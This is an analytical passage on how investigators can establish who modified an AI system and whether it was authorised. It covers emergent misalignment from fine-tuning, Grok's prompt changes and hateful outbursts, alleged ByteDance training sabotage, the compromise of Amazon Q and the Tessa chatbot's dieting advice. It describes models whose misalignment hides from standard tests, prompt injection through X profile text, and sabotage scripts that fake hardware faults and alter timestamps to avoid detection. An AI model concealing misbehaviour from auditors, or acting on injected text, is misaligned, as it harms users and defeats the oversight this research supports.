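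Schreiber and Goldstein also found that in most cases the model had almost fully learned to write insecure code before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. They therefore regard the wider misbehaviour as an avoidable result of training for too long. An investigator might see it as a sign of carelessness, particularly if the developer saved intermediate versions and never tested them. But the study's results on medical data limit this argument. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned early in training, so stopping sooner would have prevented this only by losing much of what the training was meant to teach.

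Other narrow changes can have similar effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports emergent misalignment after training on incorrect data in several subjects and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. A small amount of harmless fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment.

An investigator judging intent has to look at what people knew and did, which is also why Staeves and colleagues look for a model's intended purpose in documents. The origin of the fine-tuning data would be a good place to start. Data downloaded unchanged from a popular site suggests carelessness, while a script that inserts security flaws into sound code is hard to explain innocently. A purpose stated in the data is weaker evidence, because anyone can write that an example is for teaching. Course materials or an email from a lecturer requesting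 the examples would be more convincing.

Training records can show whether anyone noticed the effect. If a developer tested the model, saw the hostile answers and released it anyway, the harm was no longer an accident, whatever the original aim. The records might also show that somebody compared the results of several training runs and kept the worst-behaved model.

Signs of concealment, such as training data that teaches a model to deny a behaviour, could also be important. The investigator would need the data itself, because a model's denial doesn't show that somebody taught it to lie. Most of the AuditBench models that learned from example conversations failed to confess reliably even before anyone had trained them not to.

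### What the tests can't rule out

The original finding about the innocent purpose was incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that experiment with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and at first also saw almost no misaligned answers. But when they presented the test questions as material for a class, a setting like that of the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either setting. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

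The stated purpose had hidden some of the misbehaviour without removing it, and the researchers found the same with other measures that seem to remove misbehaviour. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It also behaved normally when a user wrote that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

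In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of program code, 25% were misaligned. An auditor who used only the standard questions would have judged this model nearly harmless.

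More testing helps only if the test includes the kind of prompts that could set off the misbehaviour. If an investigator tries 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no misbehaviour, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that sort. A service that handles a million such prompts a day could still produce up to 1,000 bad answers daily. The calculation doesn't apply to prompts unlike those in the test. If only rare inputs set off a behaviour and none of them resembles the test prompts, running more of the same test may never reveal it.

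Once an investigator has ruled out random variation and grading errors, the largest change measured on any prompt is a lower bound on the largest change the modification caused. The average change across a test may still overstate the average change in everyday use. For example, if a modification mainly affected answers about the moon landing, a test full of questions on that topic would greatly exaggerate its everyday effect. A careful report would give the size of the change and the prompts that produced it, and would not describe the rest of the model's behaviour as unchanged.

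## Grok and ByteDance: changes blamed on insiders

Tests like those in the audit experiments can reveal what a modification does, but not who made it or whether that person had permission. The company that runs the model usually has the records that could show this. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained three episodes in which its chatbot Grok had misbehaved in public. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern, alleging that he had sabotaged its model training. Most of what outsiders know about who changed Grok and whether they had permission comes from xAI, which had an interest in the answers. ByteDance's account is more disputed, because the former intern and his former colleagues have given their own versions.

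### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

Grok answers questions in its own app and on X, Musk's social network, where users can tag it in a post. VentureBeat reported that in February 2025 a user shared screenshots of Grok's system prompt, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. The screenshots alone could not have proved this, because a model may invent instructions when someone asks for them.

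*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the chief engineer's account. He said an employee thought the change would help and pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and, he said, hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved at any point.

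If this is accurate, one person could change the instructions for all of Grok's users without anyone else's approval. It is less clear whether the employee was allowed to do so, because Babuschkin didn't mention any rule the employee had broken. If xAI required a second person's approval, the change was unauthorised. If it let engineers edit the prompt as they saw fit, the change may have been authorised but poorly judged. An investigator would need to see xAI's policy as it stood in February.

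The line's effect is also uncertain. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the line. Somebody may have made another change, but the answers may also have varied by chance or with the search results. An investigator would have to ask the same questions many times under each version of the prompt to tell these explanations apart.

### May: a review that somebody circumvented

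On 14 May Grok began to raise the widely disputed claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user had only asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing an explanation.

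In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change violated its policies and core values, and whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

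xAI gave the time of the change in "PST", but California was on daylight time in May, so the change happened at either 3:15 or 4:15 local time. Investigators would need to know which before they could match it to a login record.

xAI didn't name the author or explicitly say that an employee was responsible, although its promise of tighter controls on employees implies it. Grok was less careful. It told a user that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, and it doubted that Musk was the culprit because he wouldn't need to sneak around. These replies are worthless as evidence. Nothing suggests that Grok had access to xAI's login records, and it could have picked up the story from posts on X, much as some of the steered models in AuditBench confessed to things they had never learned.

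"Circumvented" could also mean several things. An administrator might have overridden the requirement for a second approval, in which case the repository should show whose account was used. Someone might have edited the running prompt directly, leaving a trace only in the server logs. Or a colleague might have approved the change without reading it, and would then share responsibility. xAI presumably knows which happened.

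Bypassing review also doesn't show that an employee's superiors disliked the change. An employee might skip review because a manager is in a hurry, because they expect the owner to be pleased, or because they want to embarrass the company. VentureBeat noted that Musk had previously amplified similar rhetoric about South Africa. This makes it harder to infer from the word "unauthorized" that nobody senior wanted the change, though it isn't evidence that he ordered it.

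xAI did say that the instruction violated its values, but only after the replies had become an embarrassment. Evidence from before then would be more informative, such as messages about the change, or an objection from somebody inside the company before the press took notice.

### July: old instructions in new code

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was much more detailed this time. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to an "upstream code path" had brought back outdated instructions. Upstream code runs before the model and, in this case, affected which instructions reached it. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

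xAI found the harmful instructions with ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether a behaviour persists. It named three lines. One told the bot to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these made the bot put an engaging reply above its core values and reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

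An outsider could test the three lines on Grok, but would lack the surrounding code. Testing all eight combinations of the lines would also be useful, because a line that is harmless alone may be harmful when combined with another.

xAI didn't say who had written the update, and it didn't claim that anybody had broken a rule. On its account this was an ordinary change that went wrong, much like the hypothesis of a faulty code change in the hospital case.

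Outsiders instead suspected a change to Grok's prompts, which xAI had been publishing since May. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had told the bot over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI capabilities, told Fortune (2025) that xAI had changed the prompt on Monday, 7 July. The published instruction also required such claims to be well substantiated.

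Blaming forgotten code was convenient for xAI, since the alternative was to blame an instruction it had openly approved a day or two earlier. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction after the outburst and restored it on 15 July. The article mentions no second outburst, so the instruction was probably not enough on its own, which gives xAI's account some support. But xAI had also restructured the system by then, so the instruction may still have contributed while the old lines were active.

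Musk offered two further explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, which the prompt steers. These explanations could all be partly true, since a model may have learned bigotry from its training data, which an instruction then brings out when a user's prompt invites it. But each implicates different people, whether those who released the update, those who chose the training data, or the users.

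If xAI's version is right, the remedy it adopted in May couldn't have exposed the problem in July, because the bot was receiving instructions that weren't in its current published prompt. A public prompt shows what a company says it is using. An outsider would need access to the deployment to confirm that the running system uses the same text and nothing else.

### What the published prompts made testable

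The Decoder reports that the New York Times used the published prompts to test Grok. The newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions through its programming interface, each time under a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions but still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, was much more neutral.

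Because the reporters varied only the prompt, they could attribute the differences to it, provided that the model behind the interface stayed the same. They could not reproduce the code that feeds posts from X to the bot, so the experiment provides little evidence about the outburst of 8 July.

xAI's intended behaviour for Grok was changing, which affects how an investigator should measure departures from it. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer about political violence and promised to fix it. The prompts then changed in the direction he wanted. The replies of 8 July departed very far from the prompt of 16 May. They still departed from the prompt of 6 July, which required claims to be well substantiated, but the outdated line about not being afraid to offend was close to what xAI had just approved.

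Grok's answers could also resemble Musk's opinions without anyone having instructed it to agree with him. On 15 July, the software developer Simon Willison quoted another explanation from xAI. According to the company, when asked "What do you think?", its newest model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said because it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. Anyone can check the wording and date of the change in the public record that Willison (2025) linked to, but xAI's account of the cause is harder to verify.

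| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, according to xAI | An unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI | Not stated, though the remedies imply an employee | Not stated |
| Permission | The employee asked nobody for confirmation | "Unauthorized"; somebody circumvented the review | No claim that anybody broke a rule |
| Content | An instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An instruction to give a specific response on a political topic; exact wording not given | Outdated instructions, of which xAI quoted three lines |
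| Effect | Grok temporarily left out such sources | Replies about South Africa to unrelated questions | Hateful replies during a 16-hour period |
| What outsiders could check | The instruction and Grok's answers | Screenshots of the replies | The replies, the published prompt and its history |
| What rested on xAI's word | The employee's motive and Musk's lack of involvement | The time of the change and the circumvented review | The code update, its timing and the results of the ablations |

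A chatbot can give strange replies even when nobody has changed the system. In August 2026 users got Grok to post false accusations against Musk by writing them in their X profiles and asking the bot to repeat the text. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no formal statement from xAI, only the bot's explanation. Anyone who saw only the replies might have suspected another rogue employee. An investigator would need the full input, including the profile text, to rule that out.

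### ByteDance: three accounts of one summer

The ByteDance case involved models still in training and became public through rumours. In October 2024, Chinese social media users claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in the company's training system. According to Fortune (2024), they put the damage at up to $10 million and claimed he had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless".

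ByteDance confirmed part of this on 19 October, according to Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. It said an intern in its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training and had been dismissed in August, but it denied any effect on its commercial projects or online services. The company also said claims of 8,000 affected graphics processors (GPUs) and losses of millions of dollars were exaggerated (TechNode, 2024).

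ByteDance then sued the former intern in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. It demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). According to another TechNode (2024) report, the company said he acted because he was dissatisfied with how it allocated resources.

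In October 2026 the former intern gave his own detailed account in a podcast. He admitted interfering with a colleague's training runs but denied sabotaging the underlying system. Former colleagues responded with a technical report that describes much more extensive interference. The Chinese news sites iFeng (2026) and Huxiu (2026) compared the two accounts. Huxiu cautioned that the report gives only one side and that the former intern had not yet publicly responded to its details.

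| | ByteDance, 2024 | The former intern, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to 30 July 2024 |
| Method | Malicious changes to code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze a colleague's runs about five times | Scripts that spoiled training and imitated hardware faults |
| What it affected | A research project, with no commercial effect | One colleague's runs | An image project and a strategically important video project |
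| Motive | Dissatisfaction with the allocation of resources | Anger that the colleague was monopolising GPUs | They dispute his explanation |

The former colleagues say that they found several scripts in his personal directory. One was a reversed optimiser. Training normally adjusts the weights w in small steps that reduce the model's error L:

w ← w − η∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the size of the step. Replacing the minus sign with a plus makes the error rise, so the model gets worse as it trains.

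Another script reportedly made the GPUs occasionally wait for each other forever. When many GPUs train one model together, they must constantly exchange results, and a single stuck exchange can halt them all. If the chance of this were 1 in 10,000 at each step, a run of 10,000 steps would freeze with a probability of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Engineers who restarted the run might get through the same step without trouble and blame faulty hardware.

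If the former colleagues' description is accurate, these scripts are hard to explain as just an attempt to stop somebody's job. Huxiu also points out that a frozen run wastes GPUs instead of freeing them for others, and that the first project affected used fewer than 100 GPUs, too few to amount to a monopoly.

But a script in a person's directory doesn't prove that the person wrote it or that it ever ran. Someone else with enough access could have put it there. The former intern's admission makes it more likely that he was involved in the interference, but admitting to about five incidents doesn't show that he caused every failed run since March. His former colleagues aren't neutral, since they say he damaged their work. iFeng looked up the three people who signed the report and found that all had worked at ByteDance and two were lead authors of the video project. This makes it more likely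 that the report is genuine, but doesn't confirm its technical claims.

An investigator would have to match each failed run to a login and to a record of the script running. Another alleged script manipulated timestamps to avoid detection. If it existed, file dates would be unreliable, and the best evidence would be logs stored on a machine where the intern couldn't alter them.

The damage depends heavily on how long the interference lasted. A hundred GPUs idle for ten days would lose 24,000 GPU-hours. Idle from mid-March to 30 July, they would lose about 330,000, almost 14 times as much. Both figures are upper limits for one small project, because not every hour would have been wasted. They exclude the video project and the researchers' time.

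Whether the interference was authorised is the least disputed question. The former intern described his approach as immature and said he had complained to his superiors without success before acting. By his own account, he was able to interfere with the runs but did not have approval to do so.

ByteDance has appealed, according to iFeng. The appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, so the disputed claims remain allegations.

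Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (August 2026) reported on a similar accusation in what it called Beijing's first criminal case over the sabotage of an AI model. The court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system. It ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan, roughly a fortieth of what ByteDance is demanding from its former intern.

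### Amazon Q: an outsider with an insider's credential

A change made through a company's own account is not necessarily made by its staff. In July 2025 Amazon found malicious code in its Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to a popular code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the code to an outsider who had obtained one of the company's credentials.

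The extension's code was in a public GitHub repository, where anybody can propose a change. Amazon's build service automatically tested proposed code by running it. A companion bulletin, AWS (2025), explains that such code could copy the build service's memory and extract its access token, a credential that lets a program act on GitHub. Amazon had given this token more rights than it should have, including the right to change the repository. The outsider used the token to add the malicious code, which was automatically included in the next release, version 1.84.0.

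Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also published a hash of the affected version so users could check whether they had it. The code had reached users but could not run because it contained a syntax error. We can't tell from the error what the outsider wanted, since it could have been a mistake or a deliberate way to make a point without doing damage.

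The repository's history can show what changed, when, and under which credential, and the release record shows which version included the change. These records are strong evidence of what was modified, but they would have been misleading by themselves about who modified it, because the credential belonged to Amazon's build service. Amazon advises customers who fear a similar attack to look for unusual activity by that credential, which is sensible because a stolen token leaves the same name in the record as a legitimate one.

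GitHub accepted the change because the token technically allowed it. Authorisation was much easier to judge than in the Grok cases, because nobody at Amazon had given the outsider permission and there was no manager who might have hinted that the change would be welcome. Identifying the outsider was harder, and Amazon's bulletins refer only to a "threat actor".

A related weakness came to light in January 2026. Amazon had restricted automatic builds in several other repositories to a list of trusted account numbers. According to AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), researchers found that the filter accepted any account number that contained a trusted one. A filter meant to allow only account 1234, for example, would also allow account 912345. An attacker who managed to register a suitable number could have gained administrative rights, and an investigator who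 relied on the filter would have mistaken the attacker for a trusted colleague.

### When a company investigates itself

A company that investigates its own incident decides which records to examine and how much to publish. Its interests can also change with its audience. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage when reassuring customers and to stress it when asking a court for 8 million yuan. The two positions are compatible, because ruined research can be expensive without affecting any product.

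The explanation that an employee had acted alone was convenient for xAI because it left the judgement of the company's leaders out of the matter. Babuschkin's remark that the employee had come from OpenAI gave outsiders nothing to verify and shifted some of the embarrassment to a competitor. He also said in February that the system was working as it should, because users had been able to see the prompt and report the problem. Three months later, according to xAI, someone got another unapproved change past its review.

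The companies' explanations may still be true. Statements that harm the speaker deserve more trust than flattering ones, and xAI admitted that somebody could get around its review, while Amazon admitted that it had given a token too many permissions. Babuschkin's assurance that Musk wasn't involved may well be true, but it deserves less trust because xAI would have wanted people to believe it either way.

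Amazon's first account was incomplete, though there was no obvious attempt to mislead. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reported that Amazon initially said no end users had been affected, and later established that the code had gone out to them. Because the repository was public, outsiders could ask precise questions. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told The Stack that the proposed changes that had extracted the token were still not visible, and asked who had interacted with them. Nobody outside xAI could ask such specific questions about the change in May, because xAI's internal records were never public.

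An independent investigator with grey-box access to Grok could compare the prompt running at 3:15 that morning with the versions before and after it. The login records would show which account made the change and from which device, and the review system would show whether anyone approved it. The investigator could interview the account's owner, who might say that somebody else had used it or that a manager had asked for the change. xAI has published no response from the people it blamed, so outsiders have heard only the company's side.

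Access to messages would matter most for finding out whether anyone senior wanted the result. The freedom to publish would also matter, because if an investigator reports only to the company's management, the public must again rely on the company's word. An approval signed before the change would settle more than any later interview. But if a manager had asked for the change in conversation, even full access to the records might leave the investigator with one person's word against another's.

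## Tessa: a health chatbot changed by its supplier, and the legal tests of a permitted change

xAI never named the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. In the case of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, nobody disputes who made the change. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, said it had added a feature in 2022 that let Tessa compose new answers. In May 2023 Tessa gave dieting tips to visitors to the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. Cass says its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA says nobody told it about the change and that it would have refused.

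### The script and the trial

Researchers at several universities, including Stanford and Washington University in St. Louis, wrote Body Positive, the programme that Tessa delivered. Cass, then named X2AI, supplied the chatbot software. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the script in enough detail to show how the researchers meant Tessa to behave. The script led users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, bingeing, exercise and healthy eating. Tessa was intended for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but didn't have one.

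Tessa's handling of unexpected questions matters most for this case. When one user asked how to follow a piece of advice, Tessa replied that it didn't yet know how to answer, then repeated its previous message. The researchers accepted this limit and wrote more polite ways for Tessa to say it had no answer, all of which sent the user back to the script.

They also read more than 150,000 messages to find faulty replies. In one conversation, Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. The researchers replaced this reply with a more neutral one, which is good evidence of intended behaviour because it shows that they regarded the praise as a fault. The example also shows that a scripted chatbot can respond dangerously, so a harmful reply doesn't prove that anybody has changed the system.

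The same team tested Tessa in a randomised trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), that assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, a small effect. The odds of still having no clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in that group. Tessa had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted the thin ideal.

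These results apply to the version the women used. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, warn against assuming that a chatbot will do as well after a software upgrade. They also argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it contained a proprietary AI algorithm. Chan and colleagues had called it a hybrid, because Cass's software used AI to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative and then picked a suitable prewritten reply.

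However, Sharp and colleagues support their argument with a bad example. They quote Tessa telling a woman who had just said she hated her appearance to keep recognising her great qualities. According to Chan and colleagues, that reply came from the fixed script, and the AI was part of the remedy. Choosing among replies written by psychologists is also much less risky than composing new ones. Describing the 2022 change as "adding AI" would miss this difference.

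### The dieting advice

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors at risk of an eating disorder. In May 2023 the press reported that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa, and many people tried the chatbot, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), an NPR report, says she first asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. Tessa's suggestions included resources on healthy eating habits. When she asked for more, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA disabled Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organisation screenshots.

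This clearly departed from the original script. Tessa had answered an open question instead of returning to the programme, and had promoted weight loss to someone the programme was meant to protect from dieting. Doctors told the Wall Street Journal that the advice could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for health reasons. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the feature drew only on authoritative sources. So the advice might well have passed a test of medical accuracy. It was harmful because of who was asking, so a test would have detected the harm only if someone had written down who the users were.

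The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports Cass's estimate that about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over that holiday weekend, or 0.1%, contained unhealthy content. This figure makes the fault look rarer than it was for the people affected. If users wrote half of the messages, the rate among Tessa's own replies was 0.2%. The rate must have been higher still among replies to questions about losing weight, but calculating it would require the logs.

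NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that the organisation hadn't seen anything like this among the 5,289 people who had used Tessa. But in October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder organisation, had complained that Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones, and NEDA had passed on her screenshots. Somebody quickly removed the text. Rauws says it was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original project, says her team didn't write it.

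Both could be right if somebody at Cass wrote the snack advice. The original programme included a conversation about healthy eating, so the subject alone doesn't show who wrote the advice. The best evidence would be a copy of the script as the researchers left it and a record of later edits. Chan and colleagues write that they tracked their own changes during the study, so such a copy may still exist.

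### From "hacked" to "upgraded"

NEDA first blamed an attack, saying in a statement in Cheddar News' *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line* that Tessa had been "hacked" over the weekend. Thompson told reporters that Cass had seen bad actors trying to trick the chatbot, and Rauws repeated this in HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023). Traffic had risen by 600%, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), and some of the new visitors may have had bad intentions. But bad actors don't explain Maxwell's conversation, which began with a question any visitor might ask. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, received the same weight-loss target.

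Cass's account changed too. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quotes Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had produced such content. Rauws then told the Wall Street Journal that some of Cass's chatbots used generative AI, but did not say whether Tessa did. In the newspaper's next article, *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), he said that Cass had rolled out an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022.

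If Thompson's quotation is accurate, the head of Cass either didn't know his company had upgraded Tessa or didn't say so. That makes it harder to believe that Cass had clearly told NEDA about the upgrade. But another employee might have sent the notice, and the quotation comes from the other side of the dispute.

Nobody has published evidence linking each of the 25 messages to the new feature. Rauws implied the link when he said that AI-generated answers carried disclaimers and that the weight-loss advice came with a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. An investigator would want to check Cass's logs for which component produced each reply, particularly since the October complaint apparently had a different cause.

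### What the contract may have allowed

Rauws told NPR that the change was part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", and that NEDA's contract included it. Thompson replied that nobody had told NEDA about the changes and that it "did not and would not have approved them." She had earlier described the arrangement as having "zero opportunity for generative programming". The press reports quote no contract clause that would settle the dispute.

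The two descriptions may be compatible. Chan and colleagues distinguish between the Body Positive conversations, which the researchers wrote, and functions of Cass's wider platform that were available alongside them, including one that recognised and responded to users' questions. A contract could easily have fixed the programme's content and also let Cass improve its platform. Cass would then see a better question-answering function as an ordinary upgrade, while NEDA would see new answers about food as new content. A court would have to decide whether this was a change to the platform or to the programme's content, and calling it an "upgrade" would do little to settle that.

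NEDA didn't pay for the service, and suppliers of free software often reserve a broad right to change it, so Cass may have reserved one too. But general permission to upgrade is weaker evidence of authorisation than approval of a specific feature, especially when the customer chose the product because it could only say what psychologists had written. In a Motherboard article preserved in the AI Incident Database, a NEDA spokesperson insists that Tessa was "a rule-based, guided conversation" and not like ChatGPT. This supports NEDA's claim that it didn't know about the change, though NEDA could have signed a contract that allowed the change without understanding the terms.

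Rauws also described an incident in early 2023 that could damage NEDA's case. He said NEDA had reported an answer from the generative feature that fell outside its guidelines, and that Cass had dealt with it at once. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant, and he declined to give details because they involved a user's data. If Cass's reply to that complaint mentioned a generative model, NEDA knew about the change months before Maxwell's conversation and kept Tessa running. That wouldn't count as permission in 2022, but a court might treat it as later acceptance of the change. If the reply only said that Cass had fixed the problem, it would be weak evidence that NEDA knew.

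Cass might also point out that the researchers had expected to use generative AI one day. Chan and colleagues proposed training a more capable chatbot on the conversations they had collected, provided the scripted one proved effective. This shows that such a change was foreseeable, but not that anybody had approved it. Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development.

NEDA was poorly placed to notice the change on its own. A supplier can update a system without telling its customers, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard procedure for getting evidence from suppliers. But NEDA could have asked Tessa a few unscripted questions every month. Chan and colleagues had recommended reviewing conversations regularly even after a chatbot was finished, because later changes can introduce new faults. Their own reviews had taken each reader no more than two hours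 a month.

### Intended purpose and substantial modification in the EU

A regulator may need to judge a change without seeing the contract. The EU's AI Act has tests for this, mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

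The assessment concerns a particular intended purpose, which Article 3(12), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. An investigator can establish this purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, but these may conflict. For example, an advertisement might offer help to everyone while the instructions restrict the system to adults at low risk.

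Article 3(23), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a substantial modification. Somebody must have changed the system after it went on the market or into service, in a way that the initial conformity assessment didn't foresee or plan. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. In short:

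substantial modification = unplanned change AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

A change is therefore substantial only if it was unplanned and alters the system's compliance or purpose, so a planned change is not substantial even if its effect is large. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial change, even if the current user keeps using the system.

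Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the supplier of the hospital's surgery classifier might document that the model will retrain every month on data from new patients, with the same input features and a minimum accuracy. Retraining that meets these conditions needs no new assessment. If a technician adds an input feature, or the accuracy falls below the minimum, the exception no longer covers the change and the supplier has to apply the general test.

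The definition leaves much to judgement. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office is still drafting guidelines on the subject. For now, companies that must decide whether an update "affects" compliance have little official help.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Article 25 sets out who must carry out the provider's duties after somebody else changes a high-risk system. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer (an organisation that uses a system in its work) or other third party becomes the provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, or by substantially modifying one that remains high-risk afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of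 a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, though it normally has to give the new provider the necessary information and technical access. It doesn't have to hand over documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

A person can become a provider under these rules without having permission to modify the system. An intruder who substantially modified the hospital's classifier would count as an "other third-party". A deployer with a signed licence to modify the system may also take on all the provider's duties. The Act assigns responsibility for the modified system, while the contract or licence determines whether the owner had agreed to the modification, so an investigator has to report the two findings separately.

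These duties don't apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, it did so because the technical standards and the national bodies needed for conformity assessments were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

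### One third of the original compute

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, comes under a separate part of the Act, whose duties have applied since August 2025. Its provider has to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Thousands of developers fine-tune such models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modifier's training compute (the number of calculations used in training) reaches one third of that used for the original model.

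For a language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

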